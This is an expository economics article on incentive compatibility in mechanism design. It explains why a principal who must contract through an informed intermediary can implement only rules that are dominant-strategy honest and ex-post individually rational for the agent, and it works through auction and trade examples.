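# Dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility: what is lost when a principal must act through an informed intermediary

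## Two standards of honesty and two standards of participation

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory about how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. A seller does not know the most a bidder would pay, and a public buyer does not know what the goods cost the supplier to make. If the outcome is to depend on such facts, the people who know them have to report them, and they will report honestly only if it is in their interest. Rules are incentive compatible when honesty is each person's best policy. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, credits Leo Hurwicz with introducing the general concept under this name in 1972.

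That definition leaves open what a person knows about the others when she decides whether to be honest. A weaker standard requires honesty to be in her interest only on average over what the others might know, while a stronger one requires this whatever they know. The principal, who sets the rules and cares about the outcome, prefers the weaker standard because it rules out less, but whether she can use it depends on whom she can talk to.

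Texas bars car makers from selling to the public and leaves sales to independent dealers. In *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston*, Judge Higginbotham (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the ban against a challenge by an electric-car maker with no franchised dealers, and noted that seventeen states have similar provisions. A maker under such a ban is a principal who cannot deal with the buyer directly. The dealer is the intermediary, who offers the buyer a menu of contracts within whatever limits the maker has set. The buyer is the agent, who picks a contract or walks away. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, model this arrangement and prove that the buyer's incentives must then meet the stronger standard. Their benchmark is a centralized mechanism, in which the maker hears from dealer and buyer separately and then chooses the outcome herself.

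### Types, rules and payoffs

A party's type is whatever it privately knows. The buyer's type, $\theta_2$, might be the most she would pay for the car. The dealer's type, $\theta_1$, might be what the car is worth to him if he doesn't sell it to her. An outcome specifies who gets the car and who pays what. A social choice rule $Y$ assigns an outcome $Y(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ to every pair of types. If the parties reach no agreement, the result is a default outcome $o$, in which the buyer gets no car and pays nothing.

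Most of this theory rests on two assumptions about payoffs. The first is private values, which means that each party's payoff from an outcome depends only on its own type. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, explains the assumption with a painting. If one bidder learns how much another enjoys looking at it, she has no reason to change her own valuation. But if the other bidder knows whether the painting is an old master or a copy, his information affects what it is worth to her, and the assumption fails. It also fails when a dealer knows about a hidden defect in the car.

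The other assumption is that payoffs are linear in money. If the buyer gets the car with probability $q$ and pays $t$, her payoff is $\theta_2 q - t$. She is therefore indifferent between paying 100 dollars for certain and tossing a fair coin to decide whether she pays 200 dollars or nothing.

### The revelation principle

The simplest way to carry out a social choice rule is a direct mechanism, in which every party reports a type and the principal applies the rule to the reports. In real institutions people also bid, haggle and hold back, but the revelation principle lets theorists set that variety aside. Several economists found it independently around the end of the 1970s. Suppose a game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. The principal can instead ask each party for its type and make the move that type would have made in the game. If everyone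 reports honestly, the outcome is the same as before. Anyone who could gain by misleading the principal could already have gained in the original game by "lying to himself", as Myerson puts it, and in equilibrium no such gain exists. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of course notes, gives the example of an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. Bidders respond by bidding half their values. A direct version that halves the reported values for them is the ordinary second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid and honesty is best. The principle holds for both the weaker and the stronger standard of honesty, so a search through honest direct mechanisms covers every game the principal might have devised.

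### The four constraints

The constraints below are for the buyer, whose payoff from outcome $x$ is $u_2(x,\theta_2)$. Here $\theta_2'$ is any type she might falsely claim. The dealer's constraints are the same with the indices exchanged.

Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) requires, for all $\theta_2$ and $\theta_2'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1}\big[u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2),\theta_2)\mid\theta_2\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1}\big[u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2'),\theta_2)\mid\theta_2\big].$$

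The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the dealer's possible types, weighted by how likely the buyer thinks each one is, given her own type. The formula means that if the dealer is honest, the buyer does at least as well on average by telling the truth as by telling any lie.

Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC, or DIC in some papers) requires, for all $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_2'$,

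$$u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2),\theta_2)\;\ge\;u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2'),\theta_2).$$

DSIC removes the average, so the buyer cannot gain by lying whatever the dealer reports, even if she knows his report. There is also an ex-post standard, under which honesty is best for every combination of types provided the others are honest. With private values it coincides with DSIC, because a lie by the dealer affects the buyer only by changing the outcome, just as an honest report from a dealer of a different type would.

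Interim participation requires, for all $\theta_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1}\big[u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2),\theta_2)\mid\theta_2\big]\;\ge\;u_2(o,\theta_2),$$

so a buyer who knows only her own type expects to do at least as well as by staying out. She may still regret taking part once she learns how things have turned out. Ex-post participation removes the regret. For all $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

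$$u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2),\theta_2)\;\ge\;u_2(o,\theta_2).$$

Each Bayesian constraint is an average of the corresponding stronger ones. An inequality that holds for every type of dealer also holds on average, so DSIC implies BIC and ex-post participation implies interim participation. The converse fails because a gain in one case can offset a loss in another. Whitmeyer (2026) makes the same distinction in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, where honesty is optimal under BIC after averaging over the others' types, and under DIC for every realization of their reports. The average also depends on beliefs, so a principal who relies on BIC has to know what the buyer thinks about the dealer. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* that under a dominant-strategy rule, a seller can predict what bidders will do without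 assumptions about their beliefs.

An example from Myerson's Nobel lecture shows gains and losses offsetting each other exactly. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20. The two values are independent, and each possible value has probability one half. Each person privately reports a value to a mediator. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer reports $100, they trade at $50. If the reports are $80 and $100, they trade with probability 5/6 at a price of $80. If the reports are $0 and $20, they trade with the same probability at a price of $20. If the reports are $80 and $20, they do not trade.

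Against a seller who reports 0, a buyer whose value is 100 earns 50 by being honest and 5/6 of 80, or 66.67, by claiming a value of 20. Against a seller who reports 80, she earns 5/6 of 20, or 16.67, by being honest and nothing by lying, because no trade takes place. (Myerson does the calculation for the seller, whose position is the mirror image.) Honesty and lying both average 33.33, so the plan is BIC, but only just. It stays BIC only while the buyer doesn't know the seller's report, because once she learns that it is 0, lying earns her 16.67 more than honesty. Myerson notes in a footnote that the plan works because the traders speak to the mediator separately.

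The same plan satisfies ex-post participation, since nobody trades at a price worse than their own value. So the two stronger standards are separate conditions, even though Bachrach et al. and Thereze and Vaidya both pair DSIC with ex-post participation and BIC with interim participation.

### A test for each standard

When a type is a single number and payoffs are linear in money, there is a quick way to tell whether any payments at all could make a given rule honest. Let $Q(\theta_2)$ be the buyer's average chance of getting the car if she reports $\theta_2$, and $U(\theta_2)$ her average payoff from honesty. Suppose that the two parties' types are independent. A buyer of type $\theta$ who claims to be $\theta'$ faces the same chances and payments as an honest $\theta'$, but values the car by $\theta-\theta'$ more. Her payoff from the lie is then $U(\theta')+(\theta-\theta')Q(\theta')$,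 and honesty must yield at least that much. Writing the condition once for each direction of the lie gives

$$(\theta-\theta')\,Q(\theta')\;\le\;U(\theta)-U(\theta')\;\le\;(\theta-\theta')\,Q(\theta).$$

If $\theta$ is the higher type, the outer terms imply $Q(\theta')\le Q(\theta)$. Under BIC, then, the average chance of winning must rise with one's type, or at least never fall. If types fill an interval, letting the gap between $\theta$ and $\theta'$ shrink also gives the payoff formula

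$$U(\theta)=U(\underline\theta)+\int_{\underline\theta}^{\theta}Q(s)\,ds,$$

where $\underline\theta$ is the lowest type. The chances of winning thus determine every type's average payoff up to one constant, and with it every type's average payment. Myerson proved that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary for BIC.

The argument for DSIC is the same, but with the other party's report held fixed. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) presents both tests. For DSIC, the chance of winning, $q(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, must not fall as $\theta_2$ rises for any fixed $\theta_1$, and the payoff formula must hold for each $\theta_1$, with a constant that may differ across $\theta_1$. If types are discrete instead of forming an interval, the formulas become bounds. From one type to the next higher one, the payment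 must rise by at least the increase in the chance of winning times the lower type's value, and by at most that increase times the higher type's value.

Gershkov and colleagues also give a rule that passes one test and fails the other. Two bidders compete for one object, and each has a low or a high value with equal probability. If their types match, each wins with probability 1/2. If the types differ, each wins with probability 1/4, and half the time the object goes to nobody. From one bidder's side the chances of winning are these:

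| Own type | Rival low | Rival high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| High | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

The average does not fall as the type rises, so the rule passes the test for BIC. It needs no payments, because a bidder expects 3/8 of her value whatever she reports and so gains nothing by lying. DSIC fails in the column for a low rival, where a high type wins less often than a low one. A high bidder who knew that her rival was low would claim to be low as well.

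No payments can fix this. Let the two values be $\ell$ and $h$, with $h>\ell$, and let $p_\ell$ and $p_h$ be the charges for reporting low and high against a low rival. The high type reports honestly only if $h/4-p_h$ is at least $h/2-p_\ell$, so $p_\ell-p_h\ge h/4$. The low type reports honestly only if $\ell/2-p_\ell$ is at least $\ell/4-p_h$, so $p_\ell-p_h\le \ell/4$. Both conditions cannot hold, because $h>\ell$. The principal would have to change the chances of winning, and Gershkov and colleagues do this in the example without changing anyone's average chance.

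### Moving payments between cases

A rule can also pass both monotonicity tests and still fall short of the stronger standards because of how it charges people. Suppose that two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the higher value always wins. A bidder with value $v$ then wins with probability $v$, and if a bidder with value 0 expects to pay nothing, the payoff formula fixes the average payment at $v^2/2$. Levin, in *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem*, shows that three familiar auctions all collect exactly this. In a second-price auction the winner pays the rival's value. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, which in equilibrium is half her value. In an all-pay auction everyone pays their bid, win or lose, and the equilibrium bid is $v^2/2$. Treat each auction as a direct mechanism in which the principal places the equilibrium bid for the bidder.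 A bidder with value 0.8 then pays the following amounts:

| Auction | Rival's value 0.2 | Rival's value 0.6 | Rival's value 0.9 | Average over all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.32 |
| First-price | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 |
| All-pay | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

These three rows are equivalent under the Bayesian standards. A bidder who does not know her rival's value has the same chance of winning and the same average payment in all three, and because payoffs are linear, she cares about nothing else. More generally, if types are independent, the principal can raise a bidder's payment in some cases and lower it in others without violating BIC or interim participation, as long as the changes cancel on average for each report the bidder might make.

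Only the second-price payments meet both of the stronger standards. If the bidder knows that her rival's value is 0.2, then under the first-price payments she would rather report 0.3 than her true value of 0.8, because she still wins and pays 0.15 instead of 0.40. The all-pay payments give her the same incentive to underreport. They also violate ex-post participation, since if she reports 0.8 against a rival at 0.9, she loses and still pays 0.32. The winner's payment is independent of her own report only in the second-price row.

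DSIC alone leaves the principal some choice over payments. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* observes that adding a term to a party's payment never disturbs dominant-strategy honesty if the term does not depend on that party's own report. For example, the principal could run the second-price auction and also charge each bidder the rival's value minus one half. This surcharge averages zero, so interim participation holds. But a bidder with value 0 who meets a rival at 0.9 now owes 0.4 for an object she did not win. Ex-post participation forbids that, because it requires the lowest type to end up with at least zero against every rival. If the lowest type's expected payoff must also be exactly zero, as a principal who wants revenue would prefer, then her payoff must be zero against almost every rival. The constants in the payoff formula are then all zero, which leaves only the second-price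 payments.

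## Why an intermediary who moves first forces the stronger standard

Bayesian incentive compatibility relies on the buyer not knowing the dealer's report when she makes her own, so she can only average over what it might be. A principal who hears from each separately can keep the dealer's report from the buyer until she has made hers. When the dealer makes the offer himself, the buyer sees it before she decides anything, and the offer may depend on what he knows.

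### The game

Thereze and Vaidya first circulated their model of this situation in August 2025. It has three steps.

1. The principal fixes a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of menus that the intermediary may offer. A menu is a set of contracts, and a contract is simply an outcome, such as a quantity and a price.
2. The intermediary learns his type $\theta_1$. He offers one of the permitted menus or opts out, and if he opts out the default outcome $o$ follows.
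3. The agent, who knows her type $\theta_2$, signs one contract from the menu or walks away. If she walks away, the outcome is again $o$.

The principal hears nothing from the agent and does not observe the intermediary's dealings with the agent, so step 1 is her only means of control. Manufacturers use it when they set a floor or a ceiling on a retailer's prices, and collectors use it when they agree on a sales format with an auction house. *Regulation Design in Insurance Markets* (Bhaskar, McClellan and Sadler, 2023) studies a regulator who restricts the menus that an informed insurer may offer to consumers. Under some conditions on what the two sides know, the regulator can use the insurer's information by forcing the insurer to add specified options to each menu.

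In equilibrium the agent picks her best contract from the menu she sees, and the intermediary offers the menu that is best for him given how she will respond. The agent also infers what she can about $\theta_1$ from the menu. For example, if only dealers with a high $\theta_1$ would offer a certain menu, a buyer who sees it infers that $\theta_1$ is high. A social choice rule $Y$ is implementable through delegation if the principal can choose $\mathcal{C}$ so that some equilibrium leads to $Y(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ for every pair of types.

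### The theorem

Thereze and Vaidya prove the following result, their Theorem 1. A rule is implementable through delegation if and only if it satisfies

- BIC and interim participation for the intermediary, and
- DSIC and ex-post participation for the agent.

The two parties face different standards because they know different things when they choose. The intermediary offers his menu knowing only what he can infer about the agent from his own type, so he can only compare average payoffs and may regret the resulting contract. The agent chooses after seeing the menu, and nothing that happens afterwards can change what she gets.

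The theorem also makes the principal's problem much smaller. Just ten possible contracts give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ menus and $2^{1024}$ collections of menus, a number with 309 digits. Without the theorem, the principal would have to work out how the intermediary and the agent would behave under each collection. With it, she can search directly over rules that satisfy four familiar constraints and build the menus afterwards.

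### Why the conditions are necessary

Suppose that some collection of menus and some equilibrium produce the rule $Y$. An intermediary of type $\theta_1$ could have offered the menu that type $\theta_1'$ offers. The buyer would have responded as she does to type $\theta_1'$, and the outcome would have been $Y(\theta_1',\theta_2)$. In equilibrium the intermediary does not gain on average from doing this, so $Y$ satisfies BIC for him. He also does not gain from opting out, so his interim participation constraint holds.

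For the agent, let $C$ be a menu that type $\theta_1$ offers. Under private values her payoff from a contract $x$ is $u_2(x,\theta_2)$, in which $\theta_1$ does not appear. She may have learned a great deal about the intermediary from the menu, or nothing at all, but her expected payoff from $x$ is the same in either case:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1}\big[u_2(x,\theta_2)\mid C,\theta_2\big]=u_2(x,\theta_2).$$

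So she picks the contract in $C$ that is best for her type, whatever she believes. Since the equilibrium produces $Y$, that contract is $Y(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. An agent of another type, $\theta_2'$, picks $Y(\theta_1,\theta_2')$ from the same menu. Type $\theta_2$ could have signed that contract too and chose not to, which means that

$$u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2),\theta_2)\;\ge\;u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2'),\theta_2).$$

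The argument works for every $\theta_1$ separately, so the agent's incentives satisfy DSIC. She could have rejected the menu and received $o$, so her payoff is at least $u_2(o,\theta_2)$ for every $\theta_1$, which is ex-post participation. If the intermediary randomizes between menus, the inequalities hold for each menu he might offer and therefore on average.

Myerson's trading plan, which is only BIC, fails if the seller makes the offers instead of the mediator. When the object is worth nothing to him, his menu must contain a guaranteed trade at \$50 for the buyer with value 100 and a trade at \$20 with probability 5/6 for the buyer with value 20. The buyer with value 100 now sees both contracts and takes the one meant for the other buyer, because it is worth more to her.

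### Why the conditions are sufficient

Now start from a rule $Y$ that satisfies the four constraints. The principal needs menus that carry it out, and she can read them off the rule. For each type of intermediary she permits one menu, which contains every outcome that the rule assigns to that type:

$$C^{\theta_1}=\{\,Y(\theta_1,\theta_2)\;:\;\theta_2 \text{ can occur together with } \theta_1\,\}.$$

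Suppose that every type $\theta_1$ offers his own menu $C^{\theta_1}$, which contains only the outcomes the rule would give to the different types of agent he might face. Under DSIC, the agent likes $Y(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ at least as much as anything else on the menu, so she does best by signing it. Ex-post participation ensures that she does not prefer to leave. Neither step depends on her beliefs about the intermediary, so it does not matter what she infers from the menu.

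The intermediary can predict this behaviour, so he knows that offering $C^{\theta_1'}$ will lead to the outcome $Y(\theta_1',\theta_2)$, just as if he had reported $\theta_1'$ to a principal who then applied the rule. Choosing a menu is therefore equivalent to choosing a report, and BIC implies that the menu for his true type is his best choice. Interim participation implies that he prefers offering it to opting out. Everyone therefore behaves as the rule requires, which completes the proof.

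The auction with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives an example of such menus. Let the intermediary be one bidder and the agent the other, and suppose that the principal wants the object to go to whoever values it more. For each number $r$ between 0 and 1 she permits a menu with two contracts. In one of them the agent takes the object and pays the principal $r$. In the other the agent pays nothing, and the intermediary takes the object and pays the principal $r/2$. The agent buys whenever her value exceeds $r$. An intermediary with value $\theta_1$ who offers the menu $r$ gets the object with probability $r$ and expects to earn

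$$r\Big(\theta_1-\frac r2\Big)=\theta_1 r-\frac{r^2}{2},$$

which is largest at $r=\theta_1$. He therefore asks a price equal to his own value, and the object goes to the right person. The agent pays what she would pay in a second-price auction, as she must. The intermediary pays what he would bid in a first-price auction, which would violate DSIC if he had to satisfy it. If he knew that the agent's value was slightly above his own, he would name an $r$ just above her value and get the object for about half of what it is worth to him. If he knew that her value was far below his, he would name a lower $r$ and pay less. He knows neither when he makes the offer, so the principal may charge him in this way.

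The theorem guarantees only that some equilibrium produces the rule. In this example the agent is indifferent between signing the contract that gives her nothing and walking away. If she walks away, the intermediary doesn't get the object. The construction assumes that she breaks such ties in the principal's favor.

### Dominant strategies as choices from a menu

The menus in this proof come from a general fact about dominant strategies. If everyone else's reports are fixed, the outcomes one person can bring about by varying her own report form her menu. Honesty is a dominant strategy exactly when, whatever the others report, the rule gives her the best outcome on that menu. For a single buyer, economists call this the taxation principle. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) states that a selling mechanism is truthful if and only if there is a menu of allocations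 and prices from which the buyer always receives her favourite pair. The same holds without money. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022), a procedure that assigns applicants to institutions makes honesty a dominant strategy if and only if each applicant gets her favourite institution from a menu that depends only on the other applicants' reports. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) gives the simple example of majority voting, where a voter can choose between yes and no if the others are evenly split and otherwise has only one item on her menu.

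In a centralized mechanism such a menu is a way of describing the rule, and the agent need never see it, but in delegated contracting the intermediary gives it to her and she chooses from it. She will take the best item, so delegated contracting cannot implement a rule that gives her a worse one.

Other economists have arrived at the same class of mechanisms without assuming a principal who is cut off from the agent. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2018) looked for mechanisms that people can play well without guessing what others believe about them. These include what they call delegation mechanisms, in which one person picks from the designer's list of dominant-strategy mechanisms and everybody else plays the one chosen. Only the person who picks needs a view about anyone else's preferences. In trade between one seller and one buyer, every strategically simple mechanism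 has this form, with one trader naming a price from a permitted set and the other accepting or refusing. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) includes among these the double auctions in which one trader's bid alone determines the price.

*Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) proves the corresponding result for trades without lotteries, using mechanisms in which one trader has a dominant strategy and honesty is the other's best choice on average over the first trader's possible values. The proof uses the argument above in a smaller setting. Suppose the seller has the dominant strategy. For any given report by the buyer, the price he receives for the good cannot vary with his own report, since he would otherwise make whichever report brought the higher price. Each report by the buyer therefore amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it price, and the buyer might as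 well choose that price herself from those the mechanism could generate.

### Hiding the type behind a common menu

An intermediary could try to hide what he knows from the agent by always offering the same menu. Suppose dealers of types $a$ and $b$ both offer the menu $C$. A buyer who sees $C$ cannot tell which type she faces, so it might seem that honesty only has to be optimal for her on average over the two types.

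But the buyer signs the same contract in both cases. She has the same menu and the same preferences, and once she has signed, nothing the dealer knows can affect the outcome. It follows that $Y(a,\theta_2)=Y(b,\theta_2)$ for every $\theta_2$. If $w$ is the probability that she attaches to type $a$, her average payoff from the contract meant for type $\theta_2'$ is

$$w\,u_2(Y(a,\theta_2'),\theta_2)+(1-w)\,u_2(Y(b,\theta_2'),\theta_2)=u_2(Y(a,\theta_2'),\theta_2).$$

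The average of two equal numbers is the number itself, so the Bayesian condition for the pooled types is already the dominant-strategy condition for each of them. If the buyer is indifferent between several contracts, her choice might vary, but her payoff would not, so the inequalities would still hold. In Myerson's example, a seller could keep the buyer from learning his value by offering the same menu regardless of it. But he would then have to trade on the same terms whether the object was worth 0 or 80 to him, and the plan needs different terms.

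A Bayesian rule gains from the agent's ignorance only if the outcome still varies with the intermediary's type after the agent has chosen. The intermediary would need a contract that left something open, such as a price he announces after she signs. Menus rule out such contracts, and the theorem depends on this restriction, which is called transparency. Thereze and Vaidya acknowledge that an intermediary who could use richer mechanisms might be able to implement more by exploiting the agent's uncertainty about what he will do.

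### Selling with the help of a signal

A numerical example shows how much the principal can lose. She owns a good that is worth nothing to her. A buyer values it at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The intermediary has no use for the good, but he has seen a signal about the buyer's value. The signal is high with probability 0.8 if the value is 2, and low with probability 0.8 if it is 1. The buyer knows how accurate the signal is but has not seen it. The most surplus the good can generate on average is the buyer's average value of 1.5, so the principal cannot expect to earn more than that from any arrangement that the buyer and the intermediary both join willingly.

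A principal who hears from both of them can earn exactly 1.5. She always gives the good to the buyer and charges her according to the two reports:

| Buyer's report | Payment if the signal is low | Payment if the signal is high | Average payment if her value is 1 | Average payment if her value is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 7/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A buyer who reports 1 is in effect betting that the signal will be low. If her value is 1, she wins the bet four times in five and pays $0.8\times\tfrac23+0.2\times\tfrac73=1$ on average. If her value is 2, she wins one time in five and pays $0.2\times\tfrac23+0.8\times\tfrac73=2$ on average. So a buyer with value 2 gains nothing by claiming to have value 1, and a buyer with value 1 loses by claiming to have value 2. Each honest buyer expects to break even, which is enough for interim participation. The principal collects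 1 from half the buyers and 2 from the other half, or 1.5 on average. When types are correlated, as here, sellers can often take the entire surplus with bets of this kind.

Now suppose the principal has to go through the intermediary and turns the same rule into menus. After a low signal he offers the good for 2/3 or for 2, and every buyer chooses to pay 2/3. After a high signal he offers it for 7/3 or for 2. A buyer with value 2 pays 2. A buyer with value 1 learns from the menu that she has lost her bet, and she leaves because she can still decline. The two signals are equally likely, so the principal earns $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23+\tfrac12\times0.8\times2$, or about 1.13.

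She can do better by giving up the bet. To find the best scheme, fix the signal and let $\pi$ be the probability that the buyer's value is 2, which is 0.8 after a high signal and 0.2 after a low one. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that buyers with values 1 and 2 get the good, and let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be their payments. Ex-post participation for the low-value buyer requires $t_1\le q_1$. DSIC for the high-value buyer requires $2q_2-t_2\ge 2q_1-t_1$, or $t_2\le t_1+2(q_2-q_1)$. The principal's revenue after this signal is therefore

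$$(1-\pi)t_1+\pi t_2\;\le\;t_1+2\pi(q_2-q_1)\;\le\;2\pi q_2+(1-2\pi)q_1.$$

The principal should always sell to the high-value buyer, so $q_2=1$. After a high signal the bound is $1.6-0.6q_1$, which is largest when the low-value buyer gets nothing, and a price of 2 attains it. After a low signal the bound is $0.4+0.6q_1$, which is largest when the low-value buyer also buys, and a price of 1 attains it. The average over the two signals is $\tfrac12\times1.6+\tfrac12\times1=1.3$. The principal can't collect more from the intermediary, since he has no stake in the good and must expect a payoff of at least zero.

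A seller with no signal at all faces $\pi=0.5$. The bound is then $q_2$, so she can earn at most 1, either by charging 1 to everyone or by charging 2 and selling half the time. Three figures summarize the example:

| Arrangement | Revenue |
|---|---|
| The principal hears the signal and the buyer's value separately | 1.5 |
| The intermediary sets the price after seeing the signal | 1.3 |
| No signal | 1.0 |

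The signal is thus worth 0.5 to a centralized principal and 0.3 to one who must delegate. Half of the 0.2 difference is lost to everyone, because one time in ten a buyer with value 1 faces a price of 2 and does not buy. The other half goes to the buyer, because one time in ten a buyer with value 2 faces a price of 1 and keeps a surplus of 1.

An intermediary without a stake has no reason either to misuse the signal or to use it properly. A small commission gives him a reason to use it properly. Suppose he receives 0.02 for each sale at a price of 2 and 0.01 for each sale at a price of 1. After a high signal, the higher price brings him $0.8\times0.02=0.016$ on average, which is more than the 0.01 he gets from the lower price. After a low signal, the higher price brings him only $0.2\times0.02=0.004$. In both cases he strictly prefers the price that the principal wants. The commission costs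 her 0.013 on average, and she could make it as small as she liked.

### Which of the agent's two constraints does the damage

The theorem imposes two stronger standards on the agent, and in this example the ex-post participation requirement causes the whole loss. Suppose the principal had to satisfy DSIC for the buyer but only interim participation. She could charge every buyer 2/3 when the signal is low and 7/3 when it is high, whatever the buyer reports. The report affects neither the payment nor who gets the good, so even a buyer who knows the signal gains nothing by lying. Buyers with value 1 still pay 1 on average and buyers with value 2 still pay 2, so the principal again earns 1.5. The scheme requires only that the buyer commit before the signal comes out.

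Going back to BIC while keeping ex-post participation gains nothing. Let $q_L$ and $q_H$ be the chances that a buyer with value 1 gets the good after a low and a high signal. She pays at most $q_L$ in one case and $q_H$ in the other, because she may leave if the terms are worse than that. A buyer with value 2 who imitates her therefore gains at least $0.2q_L+0.8q_H$ on average, and the principal has to leave her that much if she is to be honest. Revenue is then at most

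$$\tfrac12\,(0.8q_L+0.2q_H)+\tfrac12\,(2-0.2q_L-0.8q_H)=1+0.3q_L-0.3q_H,$$

which cannot exceed 1.3.

In other problems, the loss comes from the DSIC requirement. Myerson's trading plan already satisfies ex-post participation. When the seller implements it, it fails only because the buyer with value 100 picks the wrong contract.

### Three nested sets of rules

Economists have mostly compared Bayesian and dominant-strategy mechanisms without considering intermediaries, and they usually apply the same standard to everyone. In the theorem, the stronger dominant-strategy standard applies only to the agent, so delegation falls between the two cases they compare.

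Take three sets of rules. The largest contains every rule that satisfies BIC and interim participation for both parties, and these are the rules open to a centralized principal. The smallest contains every rule that satisfies DSIC and ex-post participation for both. The rules that the principal can implement through delegation include all of the smallest set, because DSIC implies BIC and ex-post participation implies interim participation. They are in turn part of the largest set, for the same reason. Write $V$ for the most that the principal can achieve within each set, whether she cares about revenue, gains from trade or something else. Then

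$$V_{\text{DSIC for both}}\;\le\;V_{\text{delegated}}\;\le\;V_{\text{BIC for both}},$$

and the loss from delegation satisfies

$$V_{\text{BIC for both}}-V_{\text{delegated}}\;\le\;V_{\text{BIC for both}}-V_{\text{DSIC for both}}.$$

The order still holds if the principal adds a further requirement, such as budget balance, to all three sets. So a measured gap between Bayesian and dominant-strategy mechanisms is an upper bound on what the principal loses by delegating. If the gap is zero, the principal loses nothing, but a large gap may greatly overstate the loss.

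The sale with the signal lies at one end of this range. The intermediary has no stake in the good and receives no payment, so he never gains by lying, and the rule satisfies DSIC and ex-post participation for him without further changes. The best rule under the stronger standards for both parties again earns 1.3, and the loss from delegation equals the cap of 0.2.

A small trading problem gives the opposite case. A seller values a good at 0 or 3, and a buyer values it at 2 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. The principal wants the good to go to whoever values it more. No outsider may add or remove money, and each trade either happens for certain or not at all. Trade creates a gain of 2 if the seller's and buyer's values are 0 and 2, 4 if they are 0 and 4, and 1 if they are 3 and 4. If they are 3 and 2, the seller should keep the good. Trading only in the first three cases gives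 an average gain of $7/4$ across all four.

If both traders must have dominant strategies, this is out of reach. A seller with value 0 must trade at the same price with both kinds of buyer, or the buyer would make whichever report brought the lower price. A buyer with value 4 must likewise pay the same price to both kinds of seller. All three trades would then need a single price, and it would have to be at most 2 for the buyer with value 2 and at least 3 for the seller with value 3. The principal has to give up at least one trade. The best she can do is to give up the one worth 1, which leaves an average gain of 1.5. (Lotteries would raise this to about 1.67, still short of 1.75.)

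Now suppose the seller is the intermediary and the principal permits him to ask either 2 or 3.50. If the good is worth 0 to him, asking 2 earns him 2 for certain, while asking 3.50 earns him 1.75 on average because only half the buyers accept. If the good is worth 3 to him, he asks 3.50 and trades with the buyer who values it at 4. Every desirable trade takes place, and the average gain is 1.75. The gap between the Bayesian and the dominant-strategy optimum is 0.25, and delegation loses none of the gain. The difference comes from the seller's incentives. When the good is worth 0 to him, he asks 2 because he doesn't know the buyer's value. If he knew it was 4, he would ask 3.50, which DSIC would forbid.

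The same flexibility appears in more general trading problems. Börgers and Li compare a fixed price with a price cap, under which the seller may charge the same price or any lower one. A seller who expects few buyers to accept the capped price can lower it, allowing some trades that the fixed price would have prevented.

Dobzinski and Shaulker measure such differences in the worst case. They assume independent values and ask what share of the highest possible welfare each kind of mechanism can guarantee, where welfare is the value of the good to whoever ends up with it. If both traders must have dominant strategies and the budget must balance, the only deterministic mechanisms are fixed prices, which cannot guarantee more than 73.81%. Delegating the offer to the buyer, subject to a well-chosen minimum price, guarantees at least 74.6%. No deterministic Bayesian mechanism can guarantee more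 than 89%. The delegated rules therefore do strictly better in the worst case than the dominant-strategy rules, but these bounds don't settle how far they fall short of the Bayesian ones.

That ranking depends on the minimum price. A buyer who can offer any price bids too low, because she accepts a smaller chance of trading in return for a larger profit when she does trade. Without the minimum, the guarantee falls to $1-1/e$, or about 63%, which is below what a good fixed price achieves. Letting an informed party make the offer therefore improves the worst case only if the principal limits what she can offer.

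A comparison of revenue under BIC and DSIC can give an upper bound on the cost of delegation only if the stronger standard tightens the participation constraint as well as the incentive constraint. In the sale with the signal, if participation is interim under both standards, the principal earns 1.5 under either one by charging every buyer 2/3 or 7/3, depending on the signal. The gap is zero, but delegation still costs her 0.2 because the intermediary's customers can see the price before they agree to pay it.

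## What the result depends on

Theorem 1 depends most on the restriction that the intermediary does nothing after he offers a menu. This restriction lets the buyer see her price before she agrees to pay it. The theorem also requires private values, a single agent, and a principal who can observe the menus and forbid some of them.

### An intermediary who reports after the agent has agreed

In Myerson's trading plan, the seller values the object at 0 or 80, the buyer values it at 100 or 20, and a mediator collects their reports. The plan fails when the seller turns it into menus. Suppose the principal instead lets him offer a game in which he and the buyer each submit a sealed report of a value, and the plan sets the trade once both reports are opened. The seller offers the same game whatever his value, so the buyer learns nothing from the offer, and her expected payoff from honesty is the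 same as with the mediator. The terms can still vary with the seller's value because his report is opened only after she has committed to hers. If he offered the same menu whatever his value, the buyer would also learn nothing from the offer, but the terms could not vary with his value.

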